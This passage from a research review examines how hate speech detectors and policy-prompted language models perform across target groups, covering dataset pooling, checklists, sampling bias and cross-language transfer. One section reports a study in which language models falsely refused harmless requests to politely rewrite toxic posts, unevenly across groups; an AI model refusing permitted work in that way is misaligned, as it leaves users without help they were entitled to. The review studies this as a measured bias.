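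Some datasets are better left out of the pool. When Bourgeade and colleagues removed Waseem's sexist tweets from the gender pool, detection rose for every group in the test, even though the pool lost nearly half its training data. The detection rate rose from 2% to 10% for immigrants and from 33% to 47% for women and other gender targets. False alarms may have risen too. A developer who pools data would therefore have to measure detection and false alarms for each target group before and after adding a dataset.

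### Posts that attack two groups at once

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe how people can face several forms of marginalisation together, such as racism and sexism. *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the idea to hate speech, arguing that different kinds of hate diverge but also shape one another. For instance, an attack on Muslim women may use a stereotype that doesn't appear in attacks on Muslim men or on other women. Separate detectors for anti-Muslim hate and sexism could both miss it, even if each worked well on its own category.

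Many datasets can't represent such a post. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) notes that earlier work on identifying the groups in toxic posts mostly assumed at most one group per post. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a 2025 competition on Bangla hate speech in which systems trained on 35,522 pooled posts still had to choose one type for each post from a list that included sexism, religious hate and political hate, so a post that was both sexist and hostile to a religion could get only one label.

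With mutually exclusive labels, a model's probabilities add up to 1. If it gives religious hate a probability of 0.6, sexism can have no more than 0.4, however sexist the post is. A multi-label model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, so it can give each a probability of 0.9. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found 28 English datasets that could train multi-label models, although some of them cover related concepts rather than hate speech itself.

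People don't always agree on how to label these posts either. Bourgeade and colleagues give the example of a tweet that cites an Islamic text as calling women intellectually deficient, then says that anyone who disagrees is Islamophobic. They ask whether the tweet is sexist, Islamophobic (perhaps ironically) or both.

Their results are weak evidence that pooling helps detect tweets that attack two groups. Of the 58 implicitly hateful tweets about gender, 22 also attacked another group, most often Muslims or immigrants. The detector trained on gender data found 19 of the 58, the one trained on race data found 10, and the pooled one found 27. Bourgeade and colleagues suggest that the pooled detector may have learned to recognise hate that combines the two categories. But removing Waseem's sexist tweets from the gender data also raised the gender detector's count from 19 to 27, without adding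 any race data. Testing their explanation would require many more tweets that attack two groups, with results reported separately for those tweets and for tweets that attack a single group.

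## The case for written definitions in place of labelled examples

A pooled detector still needs labelled posts about every group it covers. Supporters of written definitions would instead give a large language model a policy on what counts as hate speech and who is protected, and ask whether a post breaks it. Because the model's general training included a great deal of text about prejudice, it may be able to apply the policy to a group for which nobody has labelled any posts. To cover hatred based on caste, a developer would add "caste" to the policy's list of protected characteristics.

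### How a policy prompt works

The developer writes the policy, usually with a definition, a list of protected characteristics and some exceptions. For each post, a program then joins three pieces of text, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) lists as an instruction, the policy and the content. The model calculates a probability for each label that the policy allows, and the post counts as a violation if

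P(violation | instruction, policy, post) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more hate and raises more false alarms. Many models also write out their reasoning before they give the label.

Unlike fine-tuning, a policy prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The policy affects an answer only when it is part of the input, so an edit to the policy applies from the next post, and two platforms can use the same model with different rules.

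The flexibility of written definitions is useful because platforms' rules differ. Girón and colleagues compared the published policies of five companies. Meta's refers to attacks on people because of "protected characteristics", X's list includes caste and disease, and Reddit's mentions marginalised or vulnerable groups. A detector fine-tuned on labels that follow one policy would be partly wrong for the others.

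### Moderation models and their hate categories

Older moderation services have broad, fixed categories. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) compared three of these services with a system that looks up passages of a detailed hate speech policy. Llama Guard 3 has one category for hate speech, OpenAI's moderation service has "hate" and "hate/threatening", and Google's Perspective has "identity attack". None of these labels shows which group a post attacks, so a customer who wants to know how well a service handles homophobia must test that separately.

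In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy as input (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Mozilla.ai's software for running them puts the policy in the system message, and the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" (*gpt-oss-safeguard*). *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model for the same purpose, which can apply policies on hate speech, harassment, self-harm and other subjects.

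Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger OpenAI model reached 46.3% accuracy on an internal test covering several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. According to TechInformed, policy-reading models can also need too much computing power and time to be practical to run on everything. A platform might therefore use a policy-reading model for a new or rare kind of hate, and a trained classifier for kinds it has plenty of data on.

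### What changing the definition does

If covering a new group takes only a new sentence in the definition, the definition's wording should matter. Melis and colleagues tested this by breaking definitions into 14 elements and recombining them. Their base definition covers content that conveys "malevolent intentions" towards people because of characteristics their group shares. They first tried describing the form of communication, the target and the harmful content in more detail, then added sentences to the best version, including a list of protected characteristics and a statement that hate can be implicit. They kept the wording of each element the same, so any difference in results came from which elements were present.

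They tested the definitions on three models, using 3,901 posts from each of HateCheck, *Learning from the Worst* and Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of real social media comments. The scores are macro F1.

| Dataset and model | No definition | Best base definition | With list of characteristics | With list and implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck: Llama 3 8B | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.774 |
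| HateCheck: Mistral 7B | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.807 |
| HateCheck: Flan-T5-XL | 0.722 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Learning from the Worst: Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.730 |
| Learning from the Worst: Mistral 7B | 0.561 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.610 |
| Learning from the Worst: Flan-T5-XL | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| Measuring Hate Speech: Llama 3 8B | 0.759 | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.715 |
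| Measuring Hate Speech: Mistral 7B | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| Measuring Hate Speech: Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.749 |

Adding a list naming race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, disability and other characteristics changed the score by no more than 1.3 points out of 100, and lowered it more often than it raised it. The models had apparently already learned which characteristics hate speech usually targets. All three datasets cover familiar kinds of hate, so the list might matter more for a group that people seldom discuss as a target of hate.

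The sentence about implicit hate made a larger difference, but whether it helped depended on the model. It raised Mistral's score by four to five points on two of the datasets and lowered Llama's on all three. Llama tended to flag harmless posts, and definitions made it flag more of them. HateCheck's own definition, which its labels follow, cut Llama's score on HateCheck from 0.848 to 0.767. A developer can't assume that a more precise policy will produce more accurate decisions.

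These are small models by current standards, and one of their worst faults has become less severe. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 94% of the HateCheck sentences that oppose hate speech, such as those calling someone a bigot for saying "I hate [group]". MiniMax M3.1 Flash made this mistake far less often when Wang and Song tested it in September 2026.

Wording unrelated to the policy can also change a model's labels. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, told models to answer as people with different personality types. Qwen2.5-7B gave conflicting labels to 63% of the posts in one dataset when given two personality descriptions that differed in only one trait.

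### Ten questions in place of one

The checklist method from Girón and colleagues never asks the model whether a post is hate speech. It asks ten narrower questions:

1. Does the post target people because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory towards them for that reason?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
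6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it urge others to commit violence?
9. Is the writer serious, and not quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity?

The model answers each question without access to its other answers, so its answer about slurs can't influence its answer about threats. Each prompt includes an explanation of the question and some worked examples. The answers form a row of ten ones and zeros, which allows 1,024 combinations.

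A decision tree classifies each row of answers. It might first check for a slur, then whether the writer is serious, then whether there is a threat. The tree learns the order of these checks, and the classification at the end of each path, from labelled posts. The method therefore still needs labelled data, but has less to learn from it. Girón and colleagues rejected a fixed rule for combining the answers because what counts as hate speech differs between datasets.

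Results are reported as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Mistral Small 24B, the checklist's AUC was between 0.08 and 0.18 higher than that of a single direct question on each of five datasets, even though the trees had learned from other datasets. Some of that gain may come from the worked examples and labelled posts, which the direct question lacked.

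The comparison with fine-tuning is closer. The table gives AUC for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study. "Other datasets" is the average AUC over the four datasets that the detector was not trained on.

| Training data | Same dataset: checklist | Same dataset: fine-tuned | Other datasets: checklist | Other datasets: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
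| HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront forum posts | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

Fine-tuning did clearly better on the dataset it was trained on, but its performance fell more on other datasets. Even there, the checklist beat it in only eight of the 24 combinations of model and training set, and in none of the eight combinations that used Measuring Hate Speech for training, the largest and most varied of the three datasets. In these tests, good labelled data did at least as well as explicit questions. The checklist's main advantage is that a moderator can see which answers led to a decision. Its main drawback is that the model has to run ten times per post, which took about 2.7 seconds for Gemma 3 27B on one graphics card.

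The trees also raise a problem for covering a new group by naming it. The group would naturally be added to the question about protected characteristics, but that question had very little weight in the trees. Most of the weight was on dehumanisation, threats, slurs and whether the writer was serious. Girón and colleagues explain that a post which dehumanises people nearly always has a target, so the question about protected characteristics adds little. If so, editing the list in that question would rarely change a verdict.

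### Whether models follow the policy

Wang and Song tested more directly whether naming a group protects it. They repeated their comparison of identical statements about different groups, this time with a prompt that included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

The gap in missed hate against women narrowed only slightly, from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Even when given the definition, DeepSeek still classified a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, although it classified the same threat against a member of each of the other six groups as hate speech.

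Leaving a group out of the definition had a clearer effect. HateCheck's definition covers national and ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigrants. Without the definition, Hy4's miss rate was 2.9 points higher for hate against immigrants than for hate against other groups. With it, the gap grew to 6.7 points. Hy4 misclassified 13 cases that it had previously classified correctly, explaining that immigrants were not on the list.

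A written policy influences a model, but not reliably in the way its author intends. Omitting a group from the policy may remove protection the model would otherwise have given, and naming a group may not add any. The evidence comes from four models, all from Chinese developers, and a single definition. A definition that spelled out how hostility to women often sounds might have worked better.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often a written policy changes a model's decisions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to keep or remove 500 tweets, first without any rules, then under a lenient policy that removed only explicit dehumanisation and a strict one that removed all slurs and offensive language. Under the lenient policy, Llama reversed 51% of its earlier removals and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the strict policy, Llama reversed 48% of its earlier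 decisions to keep a tweet and Mistral reversed 58%.

These figures overstate the models' resistance. The researchers counted every removal as a conflict with the lenient policy and every tweet left up as a conflict with the strict one, but some of those decisions were right under both policies. A harmless tweet, for example, should stay up under either. After fine-tuning on examples of the strict policy, Llama reversed at least 75% of its decisions to keep tweets labelled hateful or offensive and 5% of its decisions to keep tweets labelled neither, which is roughly what a moderator would want.

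### Uneven treatment of groups

Policy prompts can also produce far more false alarms for some groups than for others. Badhe and Tiwari (2026, *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*) gave three models the category definitions from HateXplain and asked them to sort 500 posts into hateful, offensive and normal. The table shows the percentage of posts about each group that the models called hateful although annotators had not. The columns headed "rules" show the results after they added rules learned from labelled posts.

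| Group mentioned | Posts | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: policy | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: policy and rules | GLM-5.2: policy | GLM-5.2: policy and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 11 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 64 |
| Black people | 23 | 61 | 35 | 70 | 44 |
| Muslims | 19 | 58 | 21 | 79 | 42 |
| White people | 9 | 44 | 22 | 67 | 56 |
| Gay people | 29 | 31 | 0 | 48 | 7 |
| Refugees | 17 | 24 | 0 | 47 | 12 |
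| Women | 29 | 14 | 0 | 28 | 14 |

Gemini raised false alarms on 4 of 29 posts about women and 14 of 23 posts about Black people. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Many of the posts were offensive, so some of these "false alarms" reflect disagreement over what counts as hate. The posts about each group also differ in content, and those about Black people may have been closer to the borderline.

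Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, found a similar ordering in a different task. They asked nine models to rewrite toxic posts politely, a harmless request that the models sometimes refused because the post itself was toxic. Depending on the model and dataset, the refusal rate ranged from about 3% to 32%. For each category, the researchers calculated

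bias ratio = category's share of refused posts ÷ category's share of all posts

Nationality had the highest average ratio between a category's share of the refusals and its share of the data, at 1.63. At that ratio, if posts about nationality made up 10% of the data, they would make up 16.3% of the refusals. Religion had a ratio of 1.49 and political ideology 1.36. Race and sexual orientation were between 1.16 and 1.30, disability was at 0.99, and gender was lowest at 0.81.

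The order also varied by language. In German, race and ethnicity had the highest ratio, while in Chinese the models refused disproportionately few posts about religion. This suggests that the imbalance reflects what the models learned about sensitive subjects in each language, though differences between the datasets may also have contributed.

A model may refuse to rewrite a post because it has detected hate in it, so a low ratio for gender could mean either that the model is more helpful with those posts or that it detects less of the hate in them. Refused posts also tended to be more toxic than average, which could explain part of the difference between categories. In detection, developers can work around refusals. When a model wouldn't answer a checklist question, Girón and colleagues used whichever answer, "yes" or "no", the model had given the higher probability.

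Still, hostility to women stands out in all three studies. Models missed it more often in otherwise identical sentences and raised the fewest false alarms about it, and it made up a smaller share of their refusals to rewrite text than of the data. A higher threshold for treating hostility to women as hate would produce all three results. However, only Wang and Song's test held the wording constant, and the studies used different models.

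### What labelled examples still add

The rules that Badhe and Tiwari added came from 480 labelled posts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified these posts using only the policy, and a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote rules to prevent the mistakes Flash-Lite had made. Some rules describe exceptions, which the smaller model checks first, and others describe violations. Each rule also states when it does not apply. The smaller model cites the rule behind each decision, so a program can count the errors that each rule fixes and causes. The program keeps the reliable rules, sends others back for revision and deletes those that don't help.

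Ten rules raised Gemini's macro F1 from 0.589 to 0.684 on the 500 test posts. They fixed 79 errors and caused 37 new ones. With the rules, Gemini performed about as well as BERT classifiers fine-tuned on the full HateXplain training set, which score between 0.674 and 0.687. The same rules raised GLM-5.2 from 0.529 to 0.679, although the researchers had not used that model to develop them.

On a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, the main problem was the opposite. In nine in ten of the relevant errors, the model missed an implied attack on a group. Rules learned from labelled examples raised macro F1 from 0.695 to 0.737. They also raised the rate of false alarms about the groups being tracked from 7% to 19%, but there were only 27 such posts, so the number of false alarms rose from two to five.

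Labelled examples were therefore still valuable, but a few hundred were enough where many thousands had once been needed. Models may have learned from them partly how HateXplain's annotators distinguished hateful from offensive text, and a platform with its own policy would need examples labelled under that policy.

A prompt can also include past moderation decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on HateModerate, a dataset that divides Facebook's hate speech policy into 41 labels. For each post, they added the five most similar posts from the training set, with the decisions on them, to the written rules. One model, Jev, generally became better at choosing the right rule. The other, Laya, often became more or less likely to flag posts without getting better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

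### Whether the targeted data is gone or only hidden

A developer can use a policy-reading model without building a new dataset, but the model may already have learned from many. Melis and colleagues tested three models, and Flan-T5 was the only one they could be certain had not seen the test datasets, although it had been trained on other data about hate and toxicity. It was also the only model that scored higher with a definition on all three datasets. Llama did best on HateCheck without a definition, and the researchers suspect that HateCheck was in its training data. If they are right, Llama's score comes partly from the labelled examples that a written definition was supposed to replace.

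Other evidence supports this. Girón and colleagues found that the trees relied more on the question about slurs when the model was larger, and they suggest that larger models can recognise more slurs. Models must learn those slurs from text about particular groups. OpenAI also fine-tuned its moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard, for safety classification, and *CoPE* gives a lack of specialised training data as one reason ordinary language models are hard to use for moderation. HerBERT-Guard, the classifier that did fairly well on Polish misogyny without training on it, had also learned from earlier safety data.

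Gaps in that data would carry over too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services missed much of the hate against some groups while flagging harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". It suggests that the training data contains few examples of hate against the neglected groups, and that most of the sentences containing "gay" are labelled hateful. This explanation is plausible but hard to check because the companies' training data isn't public.

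However, a shortage of examples can't easily explain the results for women, since gender is one of the most common subjects of hate speech datasets. If the models have instead learned to classify much hostility to women as personal, more data would help only if annotators consistently labelled such statements as attacks on a group.

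## Whether the group attacked or the dataset causes the drop in accuracy

Training a detector on racist posts and testing it on sexist ones usually changes more than the target group. The two datasets tend to come from different platforms and years, and different people chose and labelled the posts. If those differences cause most of the drop in accuracy, developers need better sampling and consistent labels more than separate data for each group. The case for separate data is much stronger if accuracy still drops when only the group changes.

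### How a dataset can imitate a group effect

Suppose researchers train a detector on essays from antisemitic websites and test it on tweets attacking women. A low score might mean that misogyny differs from antisemitism, or only that tweets differ from essays. At least five differences between datasets can mislead in this way:

- Each platform has its own slang and its own typical length of post. Half the comments in Kirk and colleagues' dataset came from men's forums on Reddit, so a detector trained on them learns those forums' jargon along with sexism.
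- Topics change from year to year, as they did for anti-Asian hate during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Researchers often search for posts by keyword, and the detector may learn the keywords or the topics they bring in.
- Labelling rules vary. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison of the average meaning of the words in each class of post. "Hate speech" in the Davidson tweets, which online workers labelled, was very different from "racism" and "sexism" in the Waseem tweets, which experts labelled.
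- If the harmless posts in a dataset rarely mention the target group, the group's name becomes a sign of hate.

In the experiments Yin and Zubiaga reviewed, BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 when it was trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another, even though the experiments weren't designed to change the group attacked. A 30-point drop between a racism dataset and a sexism dataset is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the change of group caused it.

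### Biased sampling in the Waseem tweets

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained the same simple classifier on six datasets and noticed that it scored higher than expected on one, the Waseem dataset. Abuse without abusive words is harder to detect, so datasets with a lot of it should produce low scores. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem dataset contained a word from a list of abusive terms, yet the classifier's macro F1 on the dataset was 80.5 out of 100. On the two other datasets whose creators had selected posts by topic, it scored 71.8 and 70.4.

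Part of the explanation is that the Waseem dataset contains many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier trained on this dataset on 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset cut the F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead cut it to 76.3.

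One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising the subjects and phrases these accounts use most.

Tests across datasets also suggest that differences between datasets contribute to the drop in accuracy. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on the Founta tweets, only 1.5 points below one trained on the Founta tweets. Both datasets were sampled roughly at random, and the abuse in them was mostly explicit. The classifier trained on Founta scored 64.8 on the Waseem tweets, although both datasets come from Twitter.

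These biases affect several transfer results for racism and sexism. When Chiril and colleagues left racism out of the training data, their detector found about 1% of Waseem's racist tweets. Since nearly all of those tweets came from one account, the test shows little about racism in general. The account's name was an insult to Islam, which may be why Bourgeade and colleagues' detector, trained only on these tweets, recognised hate against Muslims far better than hate against Black people. Scores for detectors trained and tested on Waseem's racism are probably too high, because a random split puts the same account's tweets in both the training and test sets. Both errors make the gap between categories look wider than it is.

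Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that the six datasets differed both in where the text came from and in how researchers had sampled it. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, either at random or by searching for contentious topics such as immigration and feminism. The table gives F1 on abusive posts, out of 100.

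| Source | Random sample | Sample chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments, a commenting platform | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Choosing posts by topic lowered the score by 5 to 14 points, while changing the source lowered it by 23 to 32. The two collections also used different labelling rules, so the second drop isn't purely an effect of the platform. Because Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, their results measure how hard each sample is to classify rather than how well a detector transfers. The results still give reason not to compare a misogyny score from one site with a racism score from another.

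### What the earlier transfer experiments leave open

Yoder and colleagues took equal numbers of hateful posts from each source for every group, so differences in platform or year are unlikely to explain much of their result. Their choice of harmless posts is a bigger weakness. A harmless post could mention either the group or no group, so a set might contain few harmless posts about the group.

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts about Jews, all 30 hateful posts name Jews, but only 14 of the 70 harmless ones do. A detector that flags every post naming Jews will flag 44 posts and be right about 30. Its precision is 0.68, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.81, slightly higher than the real detector's score. On a similar set about women, it would flag almost nothing and score close to 0. The drop would look like evidence that antisemitism and misogyny have nothing in common, although the detector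 had learned nothing about either.

This is an extreme case, and the real detectors scored above 0 on other groups, so they had learned more than names. But Yoder and colleagues note that classifiers often learn to associate the names of groups with hate. Wiegand and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" in Warner and Hirschberg's data were in abusive posts.

In Gajewska's Polish experiment, the general posts from Wykop.pl and the misogynous ones from Facebook differed in platform, event, labelling and category, so any of these could explain the drop in accuracy. Testing the general detector on misogyny from Wykop.pl and on other hate from Facebook would help to separate these causes. If it did well on the first and badly on the second, the category would not be the main problem.

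### Three categories inside one dataset

HateXplain allows a fairer comparison because its annotators recorded the target group of harmless posts as well as hateful ones. In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) kept only the posts for which all three annotators had named the same single group, then sorted them into ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They were mainly testing an adaptation method, but they also report how ordinary detectors performed without it. The table gives macro F1 for HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, when labelling each post as hateful, offensive or normal.

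| Category tested | Posts | Share labelled hateful | Trained on the same category | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 3,900 | 54% | 0.694 | 0.557 |
| Religion | 948 | 41% | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| Sexual orientation | 1,093 | 18% | 0.607 | 0.480 |

HateBERT lost between 9 and 14 points when it had not trained on the category it was tested on. Three other versions of BERT lost between 8 and 13. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 32 points, so HateBERT lost between a third and just under half of its advantage over guessing.

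A shortage of data can't explain the drop for religion or sexual orientation. The detector trained on the other two categories did worse than the one trained on religion, even though it learned from nearly 5,000 posts rather than about 760. The names of groups are also a less likely explanation than in Yoder and colleagues' experiment, because here the harmless posts concern the same groups as the hateful ones.

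The categories still differ in their share of hateful posts. More than half of the ethnicity posts are hateful, so a detector trained mainly on them would overestimate how often posts about sexual orientation are hateful. Xi and Singh also adjusted the detectors' settings using a fifth of the posts from the unfamiliar category, which probably made the drop smaller than it would be for an entirely new category. For religion, the same-category test had only about 95 posts, so chance could move that score by several points.

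Even so, this is the best evidence that the category itself affects accuracy, by roughly ten points. Detectors can lose 30 points between datasets. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that much of the drop in the older experiments came from the datasets.

### The same sentences about different groups

HateCheck, the set of short test sentences that Wang and Song used in 2026, uses the same sentences for each group and changes only the group's name. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based its 29 kinds of test on earlier research and on interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote sentences such as "I hate [group]", as well as similar-looking harmless ones, and inserted the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and their agreement was almost perfect.

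The table shows the percentage of sentences that each of four systems classified correctly. Two are copies of BERT, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets. The other two are commercial systems, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

| Group named | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
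| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

The two copies of BERT began as the same model, but one did worst on women and the other on disabled people. The copy trained on the Davidson tweets did as well on disabled people as on most other groups, so the other copy's low accuracy on them came from its training data, not from any greater difficulty in recognising "I hate [group]" when the group is disabled people. This supports part of the case for separate data, because a detector trained on a general dataset can miss nearly all hate speech against one group. But it might be enough to make sure that each group appears in enough hateful and harmless posts.

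Perspective's even scores show that one detector can treat the names of seven groups alike, but not that it is accurate. Since 77% of the sentences about each group are hateful, a system that flagged all of them would score 77% and one that flagged none would score 23%. Perspective scored only slightly above 77%, and SiftNinja barely above 23%.

*HateCheckHIn* (2022), a later Hindi version of HateCheck, reports similar results. One model did worst on sentences about Bangladeshis and eunuchs, while Perspective was about 60% accurate for most groups. In *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), one multilingual model's scores differed by less than eight points across ten languages. Changing the language of simple sentences therefore affected that model's scores less than changing the group affected those of the two copies of BERT.

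These tests use the same wording for every group, so they can't measure how much the wording of real hate speech differs between groups. A detector that passed HateCheck could still misclassify a remark that relies on a stereotype about one group, such as one about transgender people and bathrooms or Jewish people and banking. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding misogynistic stereotypes and other language specific to one group to HateCheck.

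### One day of Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) held the platform and date constant and used real posts. It drew 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and all 12 annotation teams followed the same guidelines.

On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues measured the detectors' average precision, which is the precision of their flags averaged over every level of recall. It was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. The score was low partly because offensive tweets were far more common than hateful ones, and detectors often gave them high scores for hate.

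They examined the hateful tweets that the best detector for each sample failed to rank in its top 1%, though they didn't calculate accuracy for each target group. Political targets were over-represented among these misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender in 7. Religion was under-represented in 10 and race in 8. So the detectors missed some kinds of hate more than others, even when the platform, day and guidelines were the same.

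The result for politics may come from differences in labelling rules. "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful under these guidelines, but many definitions of hate speech don't cover political affiliation, and a detector trained on data labelled under one of them would be correct not to flag the tweet. The result for gender is harder to explain this way, since nearly every definition covers gender.

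Tonneau and colleagues also measured how closely the targets covered by existing datasets matched the targets of real hate in each language or country. Detectors did better where the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of training data showed no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that developers gain more from covering the right groups than from collecting more posts. However, there were only 12 samples, and the detectors were scored on average precision, which tends to be higher where hate is more common. India had the most hate, at 1.7% of tweets, and the highest score, so it may account for some of the correlation.

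### Changing the language compared with changing the group

In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (October 2026), Bokaei, Magdy and Webber fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3 8B separately on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Where they had enough data, they used about 10,000 examples, half of them hateful. Researchers on target groups need a complete grid like this, with groups in place of languages. Some of the 196 scores, in macro F1 out of 100, are below.

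| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score after training on the tested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

Changing the language can leave a detector's score intact or make the detector useless. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 33 on the Arabic test, so the model learned almost nothing about Arabic hate from Chinese training data. The worst of these drops are several times larger than those between categories in HateXplain, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

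To explain the pattern, Bokaei and colleagues compared each pair's score with three properties of the pair. Transfer correlated most strongly with similarity between the languages (0.46), followed by overlap in the years of collection (0.35). It had a weak negative correlation with the difference in size between the two datasets (−0.19). The correlation with overlap is rare evidence that the date of collection may matter, but the European datasets share both a period and a language family, so the two influences are hard to separate.

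These language effects may also reflect differences in target groups. The paper's list of datasets traces the Arabic tweets to a study of religious hatred, and training on Arabic particularly helped the model detect religious and political hate in Persian. The paper also lists the same labels and definition of hate for English and French, which transferred fairly well. The 14 datasets differ in more than their languages, just as the racism and sexism datasets differ in more than their targets.

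The examples suggest that researchers should also control for how explicit the abuse in each dataset is. Detection of open abuse transferred even between distant languages. For example, a model trained on Persian recognised a French death threat containing a racial insult. Detection of abuse that relied on sarcasm or historical references usually didn't transfer. If one group's dataset consists mostly of slurs and another's of insinuation, a detector trained on the first will do badly on the second, whoever the targets are.

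### An experiment that could separate the two

A good test would use posts from one platform and one period, labelled under one set of rules. Researchers could choose two groups from each category, such as Black and Asian people, Jews and Muslims, and women and gay people. For each group they would collect 1,000 hateful posts and 2,000 harmless ones that mention the group, with similar shares of open and implicit hate. The same annotators would label all the posts. As Wiegand and colleagues recommend, researchers would limit the number of posts from each author and avoid using the same author's posts in both training and test data.

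The researchers would then train a detector on each group and test it on all six, which gives 36 scores. They would also need a second dataset for each group, from another platform and with another rulebook. If F(a → b) is the score of a detector trained on a and tested on b, then

group effect on b = F(b → b) − average of F(a → b) over the other five groups

dataset effect on b = F(b → b) − F(b′ → b)

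where b′ is the second dataset about the same group. Suppose a detector trained on posts about women scores 0.75 on women, detectors trained on the other groups average 0.60, and one trained on posts about women from the second platform scores 0.55. The group effect is 0.15 and the dataset effect is 0.20, so collecting posts about women from the wrong platform would be worse than collecting posts about other groups from the right one.

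Repeating the test with every group's name replaced by the same neutral word would show whether the group effect comes mainly from unfamiliar names. If the drop in accuracy disappeared, the detectors would mainly need training on more names. If it remained, they would need examples of the stereotypes and accusations that people direct at each group, as supporters of separate data have argued since 2012.

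The main obstacle is that hate is rare. At the rate in *HateDay*, about one post in 2,900 would be hateful towards a group that receives 5% of all hate, so finding 1,000 such posts would mean labelling about 2.9 million. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2's labels, that would cost only about $3,100 per group. But a model that tends to miss hostility to women would find only the most obvious misogyny and so create a false group effect. For each group, people would have to check the posts the model flagged and a random sample of those it labelled harmless.

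## Whether the line between hateful and offensive is the same for every group

Pooling labelled posts about several groups makes sense only if "hateful" means the same thing for each of them. If annotators call an insult hateful when it is racist but merely offensive when it is sexist, a detector trained on their labels will miss a lot of sexism, no matter how many posts about women the dataset contains.

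### What makes a post hateful

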